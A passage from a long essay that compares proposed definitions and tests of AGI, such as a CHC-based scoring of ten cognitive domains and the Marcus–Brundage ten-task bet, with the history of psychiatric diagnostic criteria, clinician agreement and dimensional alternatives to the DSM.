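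Adam Khoja, one of the authors, expects most of the missing points to need only ordinary research and engineering, as he and Hiscott argued in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). He gave a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, and later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

### Compensating for a weak memory

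People who use AI at work may be surprised by the zero for memory storage, because their assistants seem to remember a good deal. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to a "capability contortion", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. A model can take in a lot of text at once through its context window, so developers give it a project's whole history each time. The model seems to remember the project because it rereads that history. This takes a lot of computation, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

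Search is their other example. A model that often invents facts can look them up instead, which hides how unreliable its recall is. Search also hides that the model keeps no lasting record of its private interactions with a user.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) recommends publishing the grades for all ten domains alongside the total, because a high total can hide a serious weakness. A system could score 90% with a zero for memory storage, and it would then have a kind of amnesia. The paper compares intelligence to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. The total doesn't treat the weakest domain as a limit, however, because it is a plain sum, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out in proposing a different way to combine the same grades. Only the requirement of 100% for AGI makes the weakest domain a limit, since a system must then get full marks in every domain.

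The definition's most disputable choice is to treat search and long contexts as contortions, meaning strengths used to make up for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in a mode that could write out its reasoning before answering, which also uses fluency in language to make up for a weakness in reasoning. They banned search for common-sense questions but allowed it for current affairs. They suggest that genuine long-term memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, but it is not obvious why such a module should count as part of the system's mind when a searchable file of notes does not.

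Hendrycks and colleagues can defend their rules by comparing them to a doctor's memory test, in which the doctor takes away the patient's notebook, even if the patient manages well with one at home, to look for a fault in the memory itself. This defence works for diagnosis, but less well for declaring AGI. If a system with good notes could do everything over six months that a well-educated adult can, it would fit their informal definition of AGI and still score below 100%. Morris and colleagues, who care about what a system can do and not how, would have no reason to mark it down. A perfect score may therefore be good evidence of AGI without being necessary for it.

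The same difficulty arises with systems made of several cooperating agents, none of which would do well alone. The list has no domain for coordination. In a comment on AI Frontiers, which published Khoja and Hiscott's essay, a reader objected that the list treats intelligence as belonging to a single unit. The reader wrote that a group of agents could score 95% on every faculty and still fail because its members coordinate badly.

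### Weights, human abilities and graders

Giving each domain an equal 10% still involves a lot of judgement, as the weights of individual skills show. Planning and moving a mouse pointer quickly are each worth one point, while long-term memory storage is worth ten. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* starts from the same theory but measures generality with only five domains and assesses memory and speed separately. A model with GPT-5's grades would look much more general under that scheme.

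Hendrycks and colleagues concede that many other weightings are possible and say they chose equal weights to favour breadth. They also publish every grade, so readers can apply different weights. The weights do not affect whether a system counts as AGI, since it must earn every point to reach the required 100%, but they do affect claims about progress. Khoja and Hiscott claim in their essay's subtitle that "we're already halfway to AGI", but with different weights the same grades could put GPT-5 a third or three quarters of the way there.

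*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, notes that psychologists developed CHC theory independently of any verdict about AI, but that the people who adapt its tests for machines, choose the weights and certify the results are making new decisions they should disclose. The audit also finds that the definition leaves it unclear whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when somebody prompts it.

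*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that human abilities are not the right ones to test in a machine. It reports IQ-style scores for eight models on CHC-based tests, calculated by two standard methods. The first uses the share of correct answers, and the second accounts for the difficulty of each question. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 121 by the first method and 81 by the second, which would put it either well above or well below the average person.

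The treatment of missing answers could account for much of the disagreement between the two methods. They gave identical scores for all four models that returned valid answers at least 99% of the time, and diverged only for models whose answers were valid 80% of the time or less. If missing answers are the cause, the fault would lie in the scoring and not in CHC theory.

A better reason for doubt is that factor analysis works on differences between people, so it cannot find an ability that everyone has to the same degree. Nearly every adult knows without effort that a conversation partner is the same person as a minute ago, so an intelligence test has no reason to check this. A machine might lack such an ability and still do well on every test designed for people. Hendrycks and colleagues partly deal with this by adding items aimed at weaknesses of AI, such as inventing facts or forgetting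 a user's preferences, but they could test only for weaknesses they knew about. Morris and colleagues had already cautioned that researchers should check whether a psychological test suits machines before putting it in an AGI benchmark.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. Their definition is also based on whether AI matches an educated adult, so human abilities are the natural place to start, even if a machine is organised very differently inside. The definition does not establish whether the ten domains correspond to separate abilities in AI systems, which is an empirical question.

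Hand grading leaves room for disagreement too. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people will arrive at different totals, and they invite readers to judge whether a grader has been reasonable. Hand grading also lets graders use the best tests available at the time and switch to new ones when developers have trained on the old. The first published figures already vary slightly, since *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* quotes a total of 58% for GPT-5, a point above the current one. A point doesn't matter at that level, but at 99%, a lab with a commercial interest and a sceptic with a reputation to defend could each grade the last item in good faith and disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

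### Eight tasks out of ten

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage addressed that problem by appointing judges. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, they listed ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in artificial general intelligence. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice. In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

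Marcus and Brundage expected ordinary adults to be able to do four of the tasks and human experts to be able to do another two. They said the other four were at the limit of what the most capable people can do. They did not label the tasks individually, but the order of the list suggests which tasks belong to each group.

| | Task | Whose ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers and answer questions about the characters | Ordinary adults |
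| 2 | Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adults |
| 3 | Write short biographies and obituaries up to New York Times standard, without obvious inventions | Ordinary adults |
| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adults |
| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Experts |
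| 6 | Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language | Experts |
| 7 | Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, both fiction and non-fiction | The most capable people |
| 8 | Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar | The most capable people |
| 9 | Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize | The most capable people |
| 10 | Convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | The most capable people |

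For tasks 7 to 9, the AI must work with little or no human involvement. The judges have broad discretion and can take months to decide. They should consider whether a task is feasible at modest cost, which Marcus and Brundage suggest means a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Developers may tailor a system to a task to some extent, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Marcus had included cooking in an earlier version of the list, but he and Brundage dropped physical tasks so that the bet would not depend on progress in robotics.

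Of the three proposals, this one is closest to a psychiatric checklist. Each of the ten items gets a yes or a no, and a system passes if it meets at least eight. The rule for diagnosing depression is similar, since it accepts most combinations of a minimum number of symptoms. Under this proposal, 56 combinations of items would pass, and a system could pass without being able to follow a film or understand a novel.

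Requiring eight of the ten tasks also makes the rule very strict. Only six tasks fall outside the hardest group, so a system must complete at least two from that group to pass, which hardly any human could do. A reader pointed this out in a comment on the original post, and *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), a post by the consultancy Forrester, made the same complaint after the release of Astra. Forrester added that Marcus had helped write *A Definition of AGI* but then based his argument on the ten tasks, which are more demanding.

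The bet's original wording partly answers this. Marcus and Brundage offered success at eight tasks as strong evidence of generality, but never said that a system that succeeded at fewer could not be general. A demanding list does no harm when used that way, but it is misleading to cite failure on it as evidence that AGI has not arrived, because nearly every person fails it too. Morris and colleagues had the opposite worry about an earlier list of five tasks by Marcus, four of which remain in the bet. They thought that failing some of the tasks might show that a system was not an AGI, but doubted that passing them all would show that it was.

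### Which tasks AI has done

On the day OpenAI released Astra, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. The judges have until the end of 2027, but by early December 2026 some of the tasks looked likely to be done well before then.

The clearest case is the conversion of proofs into a form a computer can check. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra had then formalised and verified the solution. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a stronger form of Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have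 apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

The bet itself requires a system to convert proofs from 20 papers in different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right. Marcus and Brundage made the task easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt objected to its design, so it covers only proofs that build on results already in formal libraries or within easy reach of them. A system that can produce 17.4 million lines of checked proof can very probably do this. Litt had made his own bet that AI would not write a paper fit for a leading mathematics journal, and he conceded in 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*.

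A proof of the Riemann hypothesis also has a strong claim to meet the standard for discovery. The judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science, since it has no Nobel Prize, and how much Alpöge contributed. When OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results in October, Marcus wrote that they might be a real step towards AGI or might come from a clever technique that works only where a computer can check the answers (Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*). That objection would be serious for a single threshold but matters less for a list, because the other tasks test whether the ability extends beyond mathematics.

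Astra came close to the video-game task when it mastered ARC-AGI-3, but those games are much simpler than most commercial ones, and the bet covers "almost any new video game".

There is less public evidence on the other seven tasks. In the 2025 grading, GPT-5 got full marks for reading comprehension, which is a good sign for the task on novels, but none of the four points for avoiding invented facts. Marcus and Brundage forbid invention in the tasks on films, obituaries and legal briefs, so this one weakness could make a system fail all three, and fixing it could be enough to pass them. Whether books and screenplays pass depends on the judges' taste, and no program can check them.

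Two of the three tasks with the best evidence are in the group that Marcus and Brundage considered the hardest. An AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had satisfied the judges that one could follow a film. People usually acquire easier abilities first, so someone who can do the hardest items on a list can usually do the easy ones. With AI, the judges will have to test the easy ones too. They will also have to decide how far to combine results from different systems, since Astra played the games and other models found the proofs.

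## What psychiatry learned from lists of criteria

Marcus and Brundage set the pass mark for their ten tasks at eight. American psychiatrists have been setting similar thresholds since the 1950s, and they have measured how often two clinicians using the same list reach the same diagnosis and how much the patients who meet its criteria have in common. No comparable measurements exist for any set of AGI criteria.

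### Diagnosis before the lists

In the 1950s, psychoanalysts headed nearly every US psychiatry department. Most of them disapproved of diagnosis, and some argued that it could harm patients. Psychiatrists had no laboratory test for the common disorders, and studies from 1949 onwards found that two psychiatrists assessing the same patients agreed on the diagnosis hardly more often than by chance. At the end of a 1953 conference on how to evaluate treatments, the participants conceded that they could not judge whether treatments worked, because they had no standard criteria for who was ill or who had recovered.

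A small group at Washington University in St. Louis, led by Eli Robins, Samuel Guze and George Winokur, took diagnosis more seriously. For a study of suicide in 1956 and 1957, Robins and a trainee wrote down explicit criteria and analysed the same interviews separately. They settled disagreements using only the evidence they had, and when it was insufficient, they recorded the person as "undiagnosed".

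In *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness*, Robins and Guze (1970) set out five steps for showing that a diagnosis picks out a distinct illness. Describing the symptoms is only the first. Researchers then look for laboratory findings, exclude patients who have some other disorder, follow the remaining patients over time, and check whether the illness runs in families. When they applied these steps to schizophrenia, Robins and Guze concluded that patients who recovered well had a different illness, not a mild form of schizophrenia.

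John Feighner, a trainee in the same department, proposed a review of the research on diagnosis. The project grew to include about nine months of meetings and led to a paper in January 1972 with criteria for 14 disorders. For depression, the group started from a 1957 study by Walter Cassidy and colleagues, who had required a change of mood plus any six of ten symptoms. When a researcher later asked Cassidy why he had chosen six, he replied, "It sounded about right." Feighner's group dropped constipation, since most constipated people are not depressed, and added guilt. They required five symptoms out of eight, and they do not seem to have tested whether five worked better than four or six. They called all their criteria tentative.

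Robert Spitzer, a psychiatrist in New York, worked with Robins on a longer set of criteria for research and then led the revision of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's official list of diagnoses. The third edition, DSM-III (1980), gave every clinician explicit criteria to apply. *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* (Montero-Espinoza, 2025) explains that Spitzer's team avoided theories about causes and focused on getting clinicians to agree on diagnoses. The team hoped that evidence for the validity of the categories would follow.

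### Five symptoms out of nine

The current edition, DSM-5, came out in 2013. For a diagnosis of major depression, it requires at least five of nine symptoms over the same two weeks, including at least one core symptom (depressed mood or a loss of interest or pleasure). The symptoms must also cause significant distress or impair the person's life. Two patients can meet these criteria with very different symptoms.

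| Symptom | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood (core) | Yes | No |
| Loss of interest or pleasure (core) | No | Yes |
| Change in weight or appetite | Yes | No |
| Sleeping too little or too much | Too little | Too much |
| Agitation or slowed movement | Yes | No |
| Fatigue | Yes | No |
| Feelings of worthlessness or guilt | No | Yes |
| Trouble concentrating or deciding | No | Yes |
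| Thoughts of death or suicide | No | Yes |

Patients A and B share one item, the minimum possible when each has five of the nine on the list. But Fried and Nesse (2015) point out in *Depression sum-scores don’t add up* that three of the items cover opposites. Patient A lies awake and patient B oversleeps, so the item they share is a different symptom in each.

There are 256 possible combinations of five or more of the nine symptoms: 126 with exactly five, 84 with six, 36 with seven, 9 with eight and 1 with all nine. Of these, 29 don't qualify because they include neither core symptom (21 have five of the other seven symptoms, 7 have six and 1 has all seven). That leaves 227 qualifying combinations.

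### Whether clinicians agree

Raw percentages make agreement between clinicians look better than it is, since two people who were guessing would still agree some of the time. Researchers therefore use kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

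Suppose two psychiatrists see the same 100 patients and each diagnoses depression in 30 of them. If they assigned the diagnoses at random, they would agree on 58 patients on average, 9 diagnosed by both and 49 by neither. If they actually agree on 70, kappa is (0.70 − 0.58) / 0.42, or 0.29. Both psychiatrists then diagnose depression in 15 patients, and only one of them does in another 30.

Real clinicians did about as well as this in the trials that Regier and colleagues (2013) report in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*. At eleven academic centres, two clinicians interviewed each patient in their usual way, on separate occasions and without knowing any earlier diagnosis. Each then recorded the symptoms on a computerised checklist. The table gives some of the results for adults, including those for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

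| Diagnosis | Kappa, sites combined | Lowest and highest site | Rating used in the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia | 0.78 | 0.75 and 0.80 | Very good |
| PTSD | 0.67 | 0.63 and 0.69 | Very good |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 and 0.73 | Good |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 and 0.50 | Good |
| Major depression | 0.28 | 0.13 and 0.42 | Questionable |
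| Mixed anxiety and depression, a proposed diagnosis | 0.00 | −0.04 and 0.19 | Unacceptable |

The criteria for depression had not changed since the previous edition, so new wording cannot explain the poor result. Regier and colleagues point to the variety of patients who meet the criteria and to the overlap with other disorders. Many patients at the Houston site qualified for several diagnoses. One clinician might record depression, PTSD, an anxiety disorder and an alcohol problem, while another might decide that PTSD explained all the symptoms, so they would agree about PTSD and disagree about the other three. An editorial published with the results, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, adds that the criteria for depression cover a wide range of people, from the gravely disabled to many who never seek treatment.

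Kappa also depends on how researchers run a trial. In the trials for the previous edition, DSM-IV, they selected patients carefully and trained the clinicians to use structured interviews. Often two clinicians rated a video of the same interview, so a patient could not tell them different things. Regier and colleagues expected lower kappa values from ordinary interviews with ordinary patients, and regard those values as closer to what happens in a clinic.

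*Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter written before the results came out, complained that psychiatry was lowering its standards. It noted that researchers who studied skin lesions in children had called their own agreement of 0.39 to 0.43 "poor". The DSM-5 trials used "good" for agreement from 0.40 to 0.59.

The differences between sites may matter more for AGI than the combined figures. Clinicians used the same explicit criteria for bipolar I disorder at both sites, but their agreement was much higher at the Mayo Clinic (kappa 0.73) than in San Antonio (kappa 0.27). To measure how much graders differ when they apply a list of AGI criteria, several teams would have to grade the same model independently.

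### How much patients have in common

In *Depression is not a consistent syndrome* (2015), Fried and Nesse compared the symptom questionnaires that 3,703 outpatients completed before treatment in *STAR\*D*, a large American trial of treatments for depression. They found 1,030 different symptom profiles. Only 1.8% of the patients had the most common profile, and 501 profiles (48.6%) each occurred in only one patient. The number of profiles can exceed 227 because the official items combine several complaints, such as insomnia and oversleeping, which researchers can count separately.

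In *636,120 Ways to Have Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, Galatzer-Levy and Bryant (2013) calculated that DSM-IV allowed 79,794 combinations of symptoms for PTSD and DSM-5 allows 636,120. The number rose because DSM-5 added symptoms to cover more of the ways people react to trauma. They argue that the category has become too shapeless to be much use in research.

Such numbers are easy to misread. The 501 unique profiles make up almost half of all the profiles but belong to only 14% of the patients. *The definition and measurement of heterogeneity* explains that a count of possible combinations is only an upper limit on the variety that clinicians will meet. *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers* reports that Mark Zimmerman and colleagues looked for the 227 combinations among 1,566 depressed outpatients and found 170, about three quarters of them.

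Buss, Watts and Lorenzo-Luaces (2023), in *Methods for quantifying the heterogeneity of psychopathology*, object that counting profiles treats patients who differ at all as completely different. A patient with eight symptoms and a patient with the same eight plus fatigue count as two profiles, just as patients A and B above do. The researchers suggest dividing the number of symptoms on which two people differ by the number of symptoms on the list. The first pair would score 1/9 (0.11), while A and B would score 8/9 (0.89), even if their opposite sleep problems count as a match.

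The DSM lets clinicians label some depression "melancholic" or "atypical", on the assumption that patients who share a label are more alike. Buss and colleagues used the same measure to test this on 5,749 people from a national survey and 2,498 from STAR\*D, and found that the subtypes did not significantly reduce variety. The variety among patients with the same diagnosis is therefore real, though the largest numbers exaggerate it.

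PTSD also shows that clinicians can agree very well on who has a diagnosis even when patients' symptoms vary widely. There are 636,120 combinations of symptoms that meet the criteria for PTSD and only 227 for depression, yet agreement between clinicians is higher for PTSD, with a kappa of 0.67 compared with 0.28. In the same way, several teams might all agree that two AI systems had met an AGI list, although one could not retain information from a week earlier and the other could not follow a film.

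### People who meet no list

A criteria set can also miss people who have many symptoms. Newson, Pastukh and Thiagarajan (2021), in *Poor Separation of Clinical Symptom Profiles by DSM-5 Disorder Criteria*, analysed 107,349 responses to an online questionnaire from adults in eight English-speaking countries. Respondents rated 47 aspects of their mental life on a nine-point scale, and only the most severe ratings counted as symptoms. Of the people with five or more symptoms, 58.7% did not meet the DSM-5 criteria for any of the ten disorders studied.

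This doesn't mean that most people who need help have no diagnosis. The respondents chose to take part, mostly after seeing advertisements online, and no clinician interviewed them. The DSM also contains hundreds of diagnoses besides these ten. Five symptoms out of 47 is a low threshold, and people who met the criteria for a disorder had 20 on average, so many of the others were probably much less ill. Still, in their review of the field, *Transdiagnostic Approaches to Mental Health Problems*, Dalgleish, Black and colleagues (2020) similarly conclude from other research that many people in distress don't meet the criteria for any diagnosis, despite an obvious need for care.

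Newson and colleagues also found that two people with the same disorder differed almost as much as two people with different disorders. Their method makes this result more likely, because it compares people on all 47 items, including those unrelated to the diagnosis. Two people with an eating disorder could share all its symptoms and still look different because one sleeps badly and the other is easily distracted.

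### Where to draw the line

If symptoms vary smoothly from person to person, a cut-off of five symptoms will separate people whose symptoms are almost the same. Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, argue that a diagnosis can still be useful, as long as nobody mistakes its usefulness for validity.

In their view, a diagnosis based on symptoms is valid only if a "zone of rarity" surrounds it, meaning that few people fall between those who clearly have the syndrome and those who clearly have another condition or none. A few intermediate cases don't make the diagnosis invalid. For example, some people have the extra chromosome of Down's syndrome in only some of their cells, but they are uncommon compared with those who have it in all of them. A diagnosis can also be valid before anyone knows the cause. Doctors could reliably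 recognise Down's syndrome long before researchers discovered the extra chromosome in 1959.

Kendell and Jablensky found little evidence that most psychiatric diagnoses meet this standard. Most attempts to find natural boundaries, including one between depression and normal life, had failed, and small changes in the definition of depression produced large changes in how many people had it. They cite Kendler and Gardner's *Boundaries of Major Depression*, a 1998 evaluation of the DSM-IV criteria, for the continuity between depression and normality. But they stress that researchers had rarely done the right kind of study, so the lack of boundaries was not proven either.

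Usefulness, by contrast, varies by degree and depends on who is using the diagnosis. Kendell and Jablensky call a diagnosis useful if it gives a clinician real information about how the patient will fare or which treatments might help, or gives a researcher something to test. The concept of schizophrenia may be invaluable to a psychiatrist but of little help to a criminal lawyer. Different definitions of schizophrenia also suit different purposes. The DSM-IV definition predicts patients' outcomes well, while a much broader one works better for studying inheritance.

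For AGI, a zone of rarity would be a gap in the scores, with many narrow systems below it, general ones above and hardly any in between. The rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale looks more like movement through the middle than a jump across it. Without a gap, the cut-off has to depend on its purpose, as it does for blood pressure. An employer deciding whether a system can replace an office worker has no reason to use the same cut-off as a government worried about weapons.

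### The bereavement exclusion

Psychiatrists also disagree about whether a symptom's cause should affect whether it counts. Under DSM-IV, a clinician would not normally diagnose depression in a woman whose husband had died in the past two months, even if she had five of the nine symptoms, unless she showed signs of something worse, such as suicidal thoughts. DSM-5 removed this exclusion, so she could qualify two weeks after the funeral, but it advised clinicians to use their judgement in telling grief from depression.

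Supporters of the change pointed out that the old rule made no such allowance for people who had lost a job or a marriage, and that it could keep a seriously ill person from getting treatment. Opponents thought the change turned ordinary grief into an illness. *Diagnostic heterogeneity in psychiatry* (Wardenaar and de Jonge, 2013) lists it among the disputes that followed the launch of DSM-5. In the 2013 collection *DSM-5*, the psychiatrist Florian Seemüller began his discussion of the change with the very disappointing agreement on depression between clinicians in the field trials. Clinicians who already disagreed about depression would now also have to decide, without a fixed rule, when grief had become an illness.

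AGI criteria can also contain exclusions. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues do not credit a model with long-term memory for rereading a project's history. As with grief, a more precise test of performance would not settle whether the exclusion is right, because people would first have to agree on what they want to use the verdict for.

### Mistaking the list for the thing

Once a diagnosis has a name and an official definition, people tend to assume that it refers to a distinct thing which explains the symptoms. Philosophers call this reification. Kendell and Jablensky note that DSM-IV warned against it, but they think that printing a precise definition in an official manual encourages it anyway. If depression only means having enough of the symptoms on a list, and sleeplessness is one of them, then a psychiatrist who says that a man cannot sleep because he has depression is giving a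 circular explanation.

The items may not even have a common cause. Fried and Nesse describe evidence that some symptoms of depression bring on others. Someone who sleeps badly for long enough becomes tired, finds it hard to concentrate and feels low, and so meets four of the nine criteria because of one problem. Counting symptoms also gives each the same weight, though some matter much more than others. Among the 3,703 outpatients, sad mood accounted for 20.9% of the explained variation in impairment, and oversleeping for 0.9%.

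Reification also affected research. Steven Hyman, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, complained in 2010 that the DSM had become an "epistemic prison". Funders and journals pressed researchers to select patients by DSM diagnosis. Montero-Espinoza explains that this was hard to escape because a better classification would need new evidence, but researchers were still using the old classification to collect evidence. Some researchers have since tried to replace the categories with graded dimensions.

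According to Fried and Nesse, DSM-III was published in 1980 in the expectation that researchers would find biological markers for most diagnoses by the next major edition. In 2015, still no laboratory test or brain scan could confirm any psychiatric diagnosis, apart from some neurological disorders. Naming AIDS by its signs had led researchers to a virus within a year, but they found no comparable cause for depression. The symptom list still helped clinicians communicate and choose treatments. An AGI list could be similarly useful even if no one finds a single thing inside a machine that corresponds to general intelligence.

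### Where the comparison with AGI holds and fails

No published work comparing AGI criteria directly with psychiatric diagnosis has come to light, so the comparison is inferred from how the two kinds of list work. It holds best for procedure. People who write AGI lists could copy the field trials by having two teams grade the same system without seeing each other's marks, and publishing the kappa for every item. They could copy Robins and Guze by following systems after the verdict to see whether those that pass handle unfamiliar work better than those that fail. They could also allow "undiagnosed" as an answer when the evidence is thin.

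The comparison is weaker on sample size. STAR\*D had thousands of patients, while only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, often with similar methods and data. That makes it hard to discover which abilities naturally go together, or whether there is a zone of rarity. Even the DSM-5 trials could not find enough patients to give precise results for eight of their diagnoses. One advantage for AI testers is that they can give an unchanged copy of a model to as many graders as they like, whereas a patient may feel better by the second interview.

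Developers can also train a model on the items of an AGI list. This improves the listed abilities, but those abilities may then stop being signs of others that the list leaves out. Psychiatry has less of this problem because most patients have no reason to exaggerate their symptoms, though a few do so to get a prescription or a benefit payment, and nobody can acquire the biology of an illness by studying the diagnostic manual.

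People usually suffer from depression before a psychiatrist names it, whereas AI companies have reason to want their systems called AGI, because the name attracts customers and investors. The company that built a system is often the first to describe it as general. The DSM also requires that a patient's symptoms, however many, cause distress or interfere with ordinary life. Most AGI lists lack an equivalent rule, which would require that a system's abilities have practical effects outside the test, for instance that it can take over a job it has never seen before and keep doing it for months.

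The most important difference is that the symptoms of depression are signs of a condition, whereas the abilities on an AGI list are at least partly what people mean by general intelligence. A patient who sleeps well can still be severely depressed, so five out of nine symptoms can be enough for a diagnosis. But a system that cannot learn anything new lacks part of what would make it general, and high scores in mathematics and reading do not make up for that.

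## The case for reporting a profile and declaring nothing

People who favour a cognitive profile would publish a system's scores for each ability without declaring whether it is an AGI. They think a yes or no discards the useful part of the result, because abilities are uneven and vary by degree. For example, a system that reasons very well but cannot learn might count as an AGI under one rule and not under another, and an employer could not tell from either verdict that it cannot learn.

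Psychologists and psychiatrists have made this argument about diagnosis for decades. They have also built alternatives, which show what a profile can do and why people still want a yes-or-no answer.

### Dimensions in place of diagnoses

A consortium of researchers first published the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) in 2017. It starts from symptoms instead of disorders. The researchers use factor analysis, the method behind CHC theory, to find which symptoms rise and fall together. Narrow groups of symptoms and traits form the bottom of the hierarchy. Further up, depression and generalised anxiety belong to a group called distress, phobias and panic belong to one called fear, and both groups come under a broad "internalising" dimension. Alcohol abuse, drug abuse and antisocial behaviour come under "externalising". Some researchers put a single general factor at the top, much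 like *g* in theories of intelligence.

This arrangement helps explain why the same person so often qualifies for two DSM diagnoses. According to *Multidimensional transdiagnostic inventory of psychopathology*, depression and generalised anxiety tend to occur together because they share an underlying vulnerability. A clinician using the DSM would record two disorders, while one using HiTOP would record a high score for distress, plus narrower scores showing whether worry or low mood is the bigger problem. Someone with four symptoms of depression, one short of a diagnosis, would score only slightly lower than someone with five. As *Psychometric properties of hierarchical psychiatric symptoms on the general population* notes, dimensional profiles ignore a person's past diagnoses and assume no clear boundary between health and illness.

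A dimension can still mislead people who read too much into it. *Beyond DSM Categories* separates three claims that researchers often conflate: that certain symptoms vary together, that a score predicts how a patient will do, and that the score reflects a disease process in the body. Good evidence that symptoms vary together does not establish that the score reflects a disease process.

The US National Institute of Mental Health took a different approach with its Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), which it began developing around 2009. RDoC starts from basic functions, such as responding to threat, seeking reward, remembering, reading other people and regulating sleep. Researchers study each function using evidence that ranges from genes and brain circuits to behaviour and self-reports. A team interested in fear might recruit everyone who attends an anxiety clinic, whatever their diagnosis,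 and measure how strongly each person startles at a loud noise. This offers a way out of the "epistemic prison" Hyman complained about, but RDoC is a plan for research, and clinicians cannot use it to diagnose patients.

The World Health Organization went further and put grading into its official manual, the eleventh edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11), in force since 2022. Clinicians first decide whether a person has a personality disorder, then grade it as mild, moderate or severe, according to how badly it affects the person's sense of self, relationships and daily life. They can add any of five traits, such as detachment or disinhibition, to describe the form it takes. This system replaced the choice between separate personality disorders such as "paranoid" and "dependent". A lower grade, "personality difficulty", does not count as a disorder.

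ICD-11 still has a cut-off between personality difficulty and mild personality disorder. It also keeps a remnant of the old categories, an optional "borderline pattern" label. The WHO added it after some clinicians feared that people with borderline personality disorder would lose access to treatments designed for that diagnosis.

### A DSM with a profile around the diagnosis

The American Psychiatric Association now plans to combine the two approaches. Its *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) introduced five papers by a committee the association set up in 2024. The papers propose recording four kinds of information about each patient. The psychiatrist Awais Aftab describes the committee's example in *The Future DSM* (Psychiatric Times, 2026).

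| Domain | What the clinician records | Example patient |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Circumstances, development, other illnesses, daily functioning, quality of life | Low income, a job at risk, physical abuse in childhood, irritable bowel syndrome |
| Biology | Brain imaging, genetics and other biological measures | An overactive amygdala, a brain region involved in fear |
| Diagnoses | A broad category or a specific diagnosis, with its severity | Prolonged grief disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder, alcohol use disorder |
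| Features that cut across diagnoses | Symptoms common to many disorders | Anxiety |

The committee proposed the redesign because only a minority of patients have the classic form of a single disorder. Most have a mixture of problems, such as mood, anxiety and addiction. A clinician who knows too little to make a specific diagnosis could give a broad one, such as "psychosis". The biological column will be blank for most patients at first, because hardly any biological measure outside Alzheimer's disease is accurate enough for routine use. The committee wants the column in place for when such measures arrive.

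DSM-5 included scales for symptoms that cut across disorders, but its editors put them in a back section, and many readers treated them as optional. Readers could also overlook the separate scores in an AI profile. Hendrycks and colleagues publish ten separate grades for GPT-5, yet Khoja and Hiscott used only the total in their subtitle, as "halfway to AGI". The DSM's old scale for daily functioning had the opposite fault of combining two things in one number, so a patient could land in the same range because of either serious symptoms or serious trouble coping with everyday life.

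Aftab considers the committee's idea of a dimension underdeveloped. He uses Hopwood and colleagues' distinction between three meanings of the word. In the loosest sense, a dimension is any score that runs along a scale, such as a count of symptoms. A stricter sense requires the items to vary together as though they reflected one underlying trait. The strictest also requires that trait to be distinguishable from related traits, as distress is from fear in HiTOP. He thinks the current DSM's scales meet only the loosest standard, and he would like the next edition to include HiTOP in an appendix.

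WBHM's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* reports that the association has no strict timetable and wants an online manual that it can update more easily. By May 2026, Psychiatric News (2026) had reported that the manual would become the *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual*.

### Why the diagnoses stayed

The committee accepts that many symptoms vary smoothly in severity, but it keeps diagnoses because "clinical decision-making involves categorical choices among a set of finite options", such as whether to prescribe a drug. As Psychiatric Times' *Is a New DSM Necessary, and How Should It Look?* points out, the US drug regulator's approvals and insurers' coverage are both linked to DSM diagnoses, so a change in a definition can cut patients off from treatment. Courts and benefit offices also have to reach a decision. A judge, for example, must find a defendant either fit or unfit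 to stand trial.

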